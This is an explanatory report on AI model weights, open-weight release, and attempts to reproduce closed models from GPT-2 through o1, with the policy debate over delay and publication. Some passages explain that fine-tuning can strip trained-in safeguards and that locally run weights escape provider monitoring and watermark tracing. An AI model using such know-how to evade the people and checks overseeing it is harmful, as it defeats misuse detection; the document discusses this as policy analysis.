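# Reproducing closed AI models and publishing their weights: motives, security risks and the policy debate

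## What are model weights, and what does it mean to publish them?

Model weights are the numbers that a language model learns in training. They determine what the model does, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models secret. Customers use these closed models through an app or an API (an interface for sending requests to a model running on the provider's computers) and get back only the answers. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

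Researchers and rival firms have long tried to reproduce closed models in open form. People disagree about whether it is good when they succeed. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, but a criminal can also run it without a provider monitoring its use. The disagreement depends on what weights are and what happens to them once they are public.

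### Training, running and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. Training feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

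For example, suppose a network with one weight computes *w* × *x* and should turn 2 into 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and the output rises to 5.2. A second step brings *w* to 2.92 and the output to 5.84, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3.

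Language models learn from text the same way. The example is a passage, and the right answer is the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to its repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. No engineer writes the resulting numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the model can do by reading them.

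Developers then keep training the model on narrower material, such as example conversations and tasks with checkable answers. This stage, called post-training, accounts for a growing share of progress, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For example, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

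Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and anyone with the weights can do it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than the original training. A company might fine-tune a model on its own legal documents. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, because they are encoded in the same weights.

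Running a model does not change its weights. The computer splits the user's text into tokens, passes them through the model's layers and calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary (154,880 tokens for GLM-5.2, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis). It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of GLM-5.2's layers contain 257 blocks called experts, but each token uses only nine of them, so each step uses about 40 billion weights. The other weights must still be kept in fast memory because the next token may use them.

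### How large the files are

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights, or parameters, times the bytes each one occupies. The published counts for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 disagree. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai's repository page lists 744 billion weights, but its download page, *GLM-5.2*, lists 753 billion. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model card also lists 753 billion, but *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, gives about 743 billion. This section uses the higher figure because it matches the number of weights in the files. The lower counts probably leave out an extra layer that GLM-5.2 uses to guess several tokens ahead and speed up output. That layer's 257 experts, with 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 weights each, total 9.7 billion weights, which is about the difference between the counts.

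Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, breaks the GLM-5.3 total down by precision. Some 751.2 billion weights take one byte each (8 bits) and 2.1 billion take two:

751.2 × 1 + 2.1 × 2 = 755.4 gigabytes

The files on the site take up 755.7 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights. Z.ai also offers the model at 16-bit precision, which uses two bytes per weight and doubles the size of the weights to about 1,507 gigabytes.

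A one-terabyte portable drive can store the 8-bit version, but running it requires fitting the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. vLLM's guide specifies a server with eight data-centre GPUs of 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The weights leave about 370 gigabytes free for working memory, which fills up as the text gets longer. The 16-bit version needs more than one such server. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) put the price of one GPU of this class at roughly $32,000 in early 2025, so eight would have cost about $256,000, not counting the rest of the server. Users can also rent the hardware by the hour or compress the weights further. A version with most weights at 4 bits takes about 465 gigabytes, though compression can reduce quality somewhat.

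Full fine-tuning needs more memory, since the computer has to keep several extra numbers for each weight while it trains. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, Solaiman and colleagues put the requirement at 3.25 terabytes, four times the memory needed to load the model at 16 bits. At the same ratio, GLM-5.3 would need around 6 terabytes, or 43 of the GPUs above. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added numbers.

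Solaiman and colleagues separate availability from access because of these costs. Weights that anyone may download are available to everyone, but a university group without the hardware to run them may have less practical access to them than to a closed model with a cheap API. The cost of hardware is a real barrier for a lone amateur but a modest one for a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state.

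### Open-weight and open-source

News reports often call any downloadable model open-source. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported in those terms that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had put the weights of its largest model online. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for more than weights. Its 2024 definition for AI also requires the code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose. (De Gregorio summarises the definition as requiring the data themselves, which is stricter than its wording.)

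Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, released under the company's own licence. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists the amount of text and images in the training data, and how Moonshot AI collected and labelled them, as "undisclosed". Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it and fine-tune it, but cannot repeat the training or check what data the model learned from. GLM-5.2 is released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but a licence on the weights does not provide the training data or code.

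### From internal use to free download

Publishing the weights is one end of a range that Solaiman and colleagues call a gradient of release. At the closed end, a company uses a model only internally. It can instead sell the general public access through an API, or limit a model's riskier abilities to users it has vetted, which is known as trusted access. In all three cases, the weights stay on computers the company controls. A gated download gives the weights only to people who have identified themselves or accepted certain terms, while a free download gives them to anyone without a check.

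A model can move along the range within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and at first offered it only through its API and its own coding products. According to SemiAnalysis, it promised to release the weights two weeks later. The model's Hugging Face page dates from 25 August and has no gate. A developer can move a model in the other direction only while nobody outside the company has the weights. A gate is also weaker than it looks, because each approved recipient holds a complete copy and can pass it on.

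### Why "replicating the weights" is loose language

Reproducing a closed model means training another model that behaves like it. People sometimes call this replicating the model's weights, but only copying the file would do that. Training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs end with different weights even when the same team uses the same data. The two models may still behave much alike, so matching a closed model doesn't require having the same weights.

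Different weights can produce the same outputs, as a tiny network shows. The network takes a number *x*, computes two intermediate values (hidden units), multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The function max(0, ...) replaces any negative value with zero.

- Network A has the weights 2, −1, 3, 4 and computes 3 × max(0, 2*x*) + 4 × max(0, −*x*).
- Network B has the weights −1, 2, 4, 3 and computes 4 × max(0, −*x*) + 3 × max(0, 2*x*).

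For *x* = 1 both give 6, and for *x* = −2 both give 8. Their outputs match for every other input too, because B is A with its hidden units swapped. Yet the two lists of weights differ in all four places. Large models have far more possible orderings. A single expert in GLM-5.2 has 2,048 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has almost 5,900 digits.

Separate training runs produce different weights, not just the same weights in a different order, and the resulting models give similar but not identical outputs. A reproduction therefore recovers the closed model's abilities rather than its weights. It is a new model, trained from public information, that does about as well as the original on some set of tasks. How close it comes has to be measured, and a match on one test does not guarantee a match on another. The new model also lacks the original's safeguards unless its developer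 trains them in.

### Four routes into the open

The abilities of a closed model can become openly available in four ways. In *independent retraining*, another group uses published research and its own data and computers to train a model to the same level, then releases the weights. In *distillation*, a new model is trained on the closed model's outputs. A *leak or theft* spreads the original file against the owner's will. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. Finally, the *owner can release the weights later*, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 after eleven days and OpenAI did with GPT-2 over the course of 2019.

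A company has more control over some of these routes than others. It decides what it releases, and it can guard its files and restrict what users do with its API, with varying success. It can do very little to stop a competitor from training an equally good model from scratch. Keeping one set of weights secret can therefore delay the spread of an ability but is not guaranteed to prevent it, and much of the debate over open models is about how long the delay lasts and how valuable it is.

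### What publication changes for good

Unlike giving access through a provider, publishing weights is irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model can correct the model or switch it off for all users at once. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, copies that others had downloaded would remain. The site counted more than 400,000 downloads of the model in a month, though this figure measures requests rather than people, and other users had already posted 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Z.ai could publish a corrected model, but nobody would have to install it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the licensor has to find the user before it can enforce the licence in court.

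The developer also can no longer observe how the model is used. An API provider can check requests for signs of abuse because they pass through its computers, but a model on someone else's hardware sends nothing back to the developer. Solaiman and colleagues describe this as both a benefit of local hosting, because it keeps sensitive data private, and a risk, because a malicious user can adapt the model and produce harmful material unseen. De Gregorio adds that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, since the attacker can turn off any watermark and holds any logs. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still monitor their requests, but a user who objects can move the same weights to another machine.

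## Why do researchers try to reproduce closed models?

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 and several groups then tried to reproduce. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but people still give much the same reasons for copying closed models, and enough time has passed to see what the delay achieved and how it ended.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

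On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more in coherent English, though even on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version with 117 million weights. It withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam, phishing messages and abuse.

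OpenAI did not expect its model to stay secret for long. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and that its strategy would initially limit how many did so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

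The company then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a version with 345 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. It gave selected research partners the larger models early. One partner, Cornell University, tested how convincing the text was. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.

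### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their reproduction of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 model on 22 August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news. They followed OpenAI's outline for the data and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They removed near-duplicates, very short documents and non-English text, and left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. OpenAI had not published its filtering rules, so the students could not tell whether theirs matched. They wrote to GPT-2's developers several times but got no answer.

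*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, the pair trained ten models, of which the first turned out best, so the whole project used about $500,000 of computing, which Google donated. The thesis also reports Gokaslan's estimate that someone willing to wait more than a month for a single training run could do it for under $10,000. The original post gave the $500,000 figure, and a reader asked whether "you can too", a phrase from its title, applied only to people with that much to spend. The students soon removed the figure, saying it was misleading.

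The students compared their model with GPT-2 by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 1/√(1/16) = 4, as if it had been choosing at random among four candidates. The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane describes them as generally slightly worse than those of the full model but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version. However, perplexity does not measure how persuasive a fake article is.

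Gokaslan and colleagues argued that delaying a model's release protects people only if reproducing the model is hard and takes specialist knowledge. Two students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced the model, so they reasoned that many others could too and that withholding it would achieve little. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed one.

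But the students depended on Google's hardware. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to train large models on its TPU chips, and that it asked the pair to publish quietly. A spammer without a sponsor would have had to pay for computing time. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that a company or a state could easily reproduce the model than that anyone could.

### Connor Leahy's copy

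Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had announced a reproduction eleven weeks earlier, on 6 June. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes around 200 hours of work and about a week of training on a large cluster of TPUs, also lent by Google. He spent €600–800 of his own money and later valued the donated computing at about $43,000. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

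Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He saw himself as a hacker, and OpenAI's warnings made the project more attractive: "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing". Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, then described to him how propagandists might use such a model. This shifted Leahy's view somewhat, but he still leaned towards publishing.

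A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of very capable AI, then tried a different argument. He told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that later models might be dangerous and their developers would need time to check them without others rushing to publish first. He said the field should get used to allowing that time now. Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane that the prevailing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

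The model also turned out to be much weaker than Leahy had believed. With OpenAI's help, he measured a perplexity of 43.79 on WikiText-2, a standard test set, against 18.67 for GPT-2. The scores were 109.47 against 8.63 on LAMBADA and 202.29 against 36.51 on Penn Treebank. In his *Addendum* (2019), he judged his model no more dangerous as a text generator than the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but differences in the training setup had made his model worse. He had missed this weakness in his first evaluation, partly because he had let test data mix with training data.

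Leahy still had two reasons to withhold the model. Someone could train its weights further to get a better model for less than the cost of starting over, and publishing them would have undercut what he was now saying about norms. He later became a principal of EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models.

### What OpenAI saw by November

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models themselves. One partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which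 showed that misuse was possible. In another Cornell test, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

The finding on misuse is weak evidence that publication was safe. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, and OpenGPT-2 had been online for just eleven weeks. Anyone who had used the models for spam would also have had no reason to report it. The finding would be the same whether the danger had been exaggerated or the delay had prevented misuse.

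Shevlane estimates that the strategy kept malicious actors from obtaining a comparable model for four to seven months. Reproductions may have shortened the delay. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had kept to its original plan with the November release, although others had published larger models. But an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

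### The motives, and what each requires

Publishing the weights of a copy ends the delay for everyone, whatever the reason for making it. But some reasons for making a copy do not require publishing it.

For science, the students' dataset may have mattered more than their model. Gokaslan said in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) that the dataset had become a standard resource for researchers because OpenAI had never released its own data or training code. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February 2023, and Facebook had used the dataset to train its RoBERTa model. A dataset makes the next reproduction easier but, unlike a language model, can't be used to generate phishing messages. In an interview with Brook (2025) in *AI's Robin Hood*, Gokaslan still described the aim as shared progress: "How can you help not just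 accelerate your own research, but everyone's research?"

Other researchers want to check a developer's claims. In February 2019, VentureBeat complained in *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* that outsiders could not fully verify GPT-2's results. Researchers can test such claims by training a copy and reporting its scores. They can keep the weights private, but others then have to trust the report. A failed copy proves little, because the person who made it may be at fault, as Leahy was.

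In January 2025, Hugging Face set out to reproduce R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published the model's weights but not its training code or data. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* describes the aim as rebuilding the missing parts of R1 to "validate its claims" and to show how reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves reasoning. The weights were already public, so the project could not make them available sooner.

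The objection about lost time is strongest against the argument from defence. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that not releasing such models was the greatest danger, because researchers would have no answer when adversaries built their own. OpenAI's tests partly support him, since detectors worked better when trained on the output of larger models. But OpenAI's best detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had estimated that a practical system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Publication therefore gave attackers a working model while defenders still lacked an adequate detector. Zellers's team at first compromised by sending its largest model only to researchers who asked by email, though Zellers did little vetting beyond searching for their names online.

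Low cost is partly a motive in itself, and it also makes the other motives practical. Sherwood News' *AI researchers trained an OpenAI competitor in 26 minutes* reported that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington trained a reasoning model called s1 for under $50 in 2025. That paid only for the last step, training an existing model on answers from Google's Gemini. Costs also fall over time, which shortens the delay created by withholding a model, even if nobody sets out to defeat it. Willison's (2024) *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* reported that by 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in that time and for that price.

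Independence from a supplier was hardly a motive in 2019, because OpenAI was not selling access to GPT-2. It matters more now that companies build products on closed models. Gokaslan told Brook that he wants people "to be able to build their own small version of these models" or to fine-tune an existing one. API access cannot offer that, so this motive does require public weights. They rarely need to be published immediately, though, because a six-month-old model can still free a company from its supplier.

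A supplier can also publish weights to protect its position. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed its board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 before a competitor did. He argued that this would discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (court records reproduced in Willison, 2026). If that happened, users would have an open model but fewer independent developers to choose from.

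Leahy at first acted in protest against secrecy, and some developers still start projects for that reason. In April 2026 a developer, Kye Gomez, started OpenMythos because Anthropic had published no technical paper on its Claude Mythos model, according to TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026). OpenMythos supplies code for a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which is a guess at how Mythos works. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and opened a model of that class to the public in June. OpenMythos did not shorten that delay, because its code came without the original's training.

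People can also protest against closed models without reproducing them. In 2019 the EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI's release strategy and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Many people who publish a reproduction argue that another group would soon have released an equivalent model anyway. They conclude that publishing adds little harm, while holding back denies honest users the benefits. Gokaslan and colleagues gave this as a reason for releasing OpenGPT-2, noting that their efforts were "not unique".

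Others were indeed able to reproduce GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, but none had published a full-size copy. Hugging Face held back, and so did the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which thought the risk was exaggerated but deferred to colleagues who had studied it. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published only the code. In September, after OpenGPT-2 had appeared, Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-weight model and the Grover team released its largest one. The Grover team explained that other large models were already public, so little harm could follow. A group that publishes because it expects others to do so can thus make that more likely, since each release gives the next group an excuse.

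Restraint is still fragile, because a single group can end it by publishing. If each of five groups independently has a one-in-ten chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty groups, it is 88%. Delaying publication therefore depends heavily on how many groups can afford to make a copy. Far fewer can afford a frontier model today than could afford GPT-2, but some of them, such as Moonshot AI, publish weights as part of their business.

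Even if publication is certain, delaying it helps when people use the extra months well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. As a warning, it cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked twelve days after its developer began offering a hosted version.

A 2026 version of the argument concerns building models rather than publishing them. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one AI company would slow progress by less than 10%, and only if its staff and computing power went unused, which is implausible. More likely, they would go to competitors and progress would speed up, because the leading project would have more of both. That may be right about a race among several well-funded companies, but it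 applies poorly to a group deciding whether to be the first to publish a model at a given level. If nobody else is ready to publish, that group alone decides when such a model is released.

In August 2019, Clark defended the GPT-2 decision as practice for handling high-stakes research. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples, and that if there were none, OpenAI had to create them. Google and Microsoft followed the example for a while, withholding the weights of large language models in early 2020. By 2024 Clark was more cautious. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can predict an event correctly but get the timing wrong. He saw a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

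## How close have independent reproductions come?

OpenAI described its next large model, GPT-3, in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and outsiders could use it only through an API. Nobody published an equally good open version for 23 months. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and an open-weight rival followed four months later.

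The attempts to reproduce closed models from 2019 to 2024 had known targets and measured results, so they show how close each copy came and what held it back. The results are dated, though. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3 or o1, and they trail the best closed models by months.

### GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs of the time. A single V100 would have needed 405 years, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Very few groups could pay for that much computing.

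Connor Leahy, who had withheld his GPT-2 copy a year earlier, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020. By its own account, EleutherAI began as a chat server for people who "wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open". OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers first built their own collection, the Pile, which contains 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions and computer code. They then trained two models called GPT-Neo on idle Google chips and published them in March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about*. The larger model had 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-3 had about 65 times as many.

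GPT-J followed in June 2021 with 6 billion weights, after about five weeks of training. InfoQ (2021) reported that it was about as accurate as a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, one of several smaller models OpenAI had trained alongside the full one. The volunteers who built GPT-J had not matched the full GPT-3.

Their largest attempt was GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) compared the model with the full GPT-3 on tasks without worked examples, and it trailed on nearly all of them. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 72.0% against GPT-3's 75.2%. The gap was much wider on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, at 25.9% against 40.9%. GPT-3 has nearly nine times as many weights, which gives it more room to store facts. GPT-NeoX-20B did better at arithmetic, possibly because the Pile contains many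 equations.

Meta produced the first full-size copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and did worse on three, with unclear results on some others. When Meta's researchers ran one reading test on GPT-3 through its API, they could not reproduce the score OpenAI had published, so differences in testing may explain some of the measured gap. Despite the similar task scores, OPT-175B showed more bias on a test of social stereotypes, scoring 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2.

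Meta gave the full OPT-175B only to researchers who applied. Two months later BigScience, a large research collaboration led by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a multilingual model of the same size that anyone could download under a licence with 13 restrictions on use. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) describes HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers ran on 30 models from 12 developers, including BLOOM. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 on HELM's English tasks. It was behind OPT-175B and InstructGPT, the improved version of GPT-3 with which OpenAI had already replaced the original.

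Companies that kept their models closed caught up with GPT-3 much sooner. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication but did not release it. The 23 months therefore measure how long it took for a group to share a model that matched GPT-3, which was much longer than it took to build one.

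### DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. Open image generators were poor then. EleutherAI's volunteers had found a way to steer existing image models with text, which saved tens or hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, but the group conceded that the results were "clearly worse" than those of the original 2021 DALL-E.

Stable Diffusion closed most of the gap in August 2022. Researchers in Munich developed its method with the company Runway, and the start-up Stability AI paid for the computing. The model works on a compressed version of the image and expands it only at the end, so it needs much less computation. Training took about 150,000 GPU-hours, which Stability AI's chief executive valued at $600,000.

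Whether Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 depends on the measure. The usual automatic score compares generated pictures statistically with real photographs, and lower is better. OpenAI reported 10.39 for DALL-E 2, and researchers at Adobe and two universities later measured 9.62 for version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. But this score is a poor measure of whether the model drew what the user asked for. When Stanford researchers asked people in 2023 how well pictures fitted their descriptions, DALL-E 2 came first.

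### The LLaMA leak and its aftermath

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta had used 2,048 A100 GPUs for about five months to develop them, according to *LLaMA* (2023). It published the method and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another. Within about a week a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

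The leak put LLaMA's original weights in circulation, so nobody needed to reproduce its abilities. But it did not give anyone permission to use the weights. A company that built a product on them risked a lawsuit, so two projects set out to make a legal equivalent.

RedPajama, led by the start-up Together, rebuilt the training data from the description in Meta's paper and published 1.2 trillion tokens in April 2023. Its 7-billion-weight model, finished in June, scored about four points below Meta's on HELM. OpenLLaMA, by two researchers at Berkeley, used the same data and did better. Its 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight models averaged 0.55 and 0.57 over a range of standard tasks, the same as Meta's models of those sizes. Neither project published a copy of the 65-billion-weight model. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, which removed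 the main reason to make such a copy.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them, which makes it useful for designing drugs. The company described the method in detail in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. After many protested, Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and offered academics the weights for non-commercial work.

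Drug companies still could not use those weights, and several groups built alternatives. Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery, appeared four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Its developers reported a success rate of 77% on a standard test of placing drug-like molecules on proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT, followed nine days after Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 weights. Its developers also published the training code, and *PoseX* (2025) describes Boltz-1's performance as competitive. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described a third alternative, Protenix, in January 2025.

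*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above its Boltz reproductions at predicting protein structures. But Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how tightly a molecule binds to its target. A chemist choosing which molecules to make may find that more useful than slightly more accurate structures.

### o1

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and hid the full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek gave its existing base model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and reinforced the correct attempts.

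DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% against o1's 75.7%. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the base model, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been fully independent.

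Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to rebuild R1, got less far. By May 2025 it had finished the first of three planned steps, training a small model on reasoning generated by R1. The model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for a small model that DeepSeek had made in the same way. On an easier mathematics test it scored 89.0%, against 93.5% for DeepSeek's. Open-R1 had reproduced DeepSeek's small model but not R1 itself, even though R1's weights were public.

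### The results side by side

Delays run from the announcement of the target. For o1, that means the preview.

| Target | Reproduction | Delay | Computing power or cost | Result against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | 10 months | Idle Google chips | No match; 65 times smaller |
| GPT-3 | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 12 months | About 5 weeks on a Google TPU cluster | Level with the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 |
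| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 months | 96 A100s for 1,830 hours | Behind on nearly all language tasks |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | 992 A100s over 2 months | Similar on 10 tasks, worse on 3 |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM (BigScience) | 25 months | 384 A100s for 3.5 months | Roughly level on HELM |
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion | 4.5 months | 150,000 GPU-hours, about $600,000 | Similar image quality; followed descriptions less well |
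| LLaMA | RedPajama 7B | 3.5 months | US government supercomputer | About 4 points behind on HELM |
| LLaMA | OpenLLaMA 7B and 13B | Under 4 months | Google TPUs | Same average score |
| AlphaFold 3 | Chai-1 | 4 months | – | 77% against 76% on placing molecules |
| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 (MIT) | 6 months | About a quarter of the original's training | Competitive, but weaker on protein structure |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protenix (ByteDance) | 8 months | – | Close, on its developers' tests |
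| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | $294,000, plus $5.6 million for the base model | Level in mathematics, behind in science |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-R1 7B | 4 months | – | Matched DeepSeek's small model, not R1 |

The shorter delays after 2022 do not prove that copying became easier in general. The copies of LLaMA were small, and Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold 3 are much cheaper to train than a large language model. R1 is the only open-weight language model in the table that nearly matched the best closed one within months, and it came from a company with its own computing cluster and a strong base model.

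### What decides success

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies computing power as the main obstacle to reproducing models like GPT-3. Most of the independent groups depended on a sponsor. Google lent chips for GPT-Neo, the cloud company CoreWeave provided the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, and the French and American governments supplied supercomputers for BLOOM and RedPajama. Groups that waited also benefited from better hardware. GPT-3's 405 GPU-years equal about 3.5 million GPU-hours. OPT-175B needed similar computation but used newer chips, and *LLaMA* assumes it trained for 34 days on 992 GPUs, or about 810,000 GPU-hours, less than a quarter as many.

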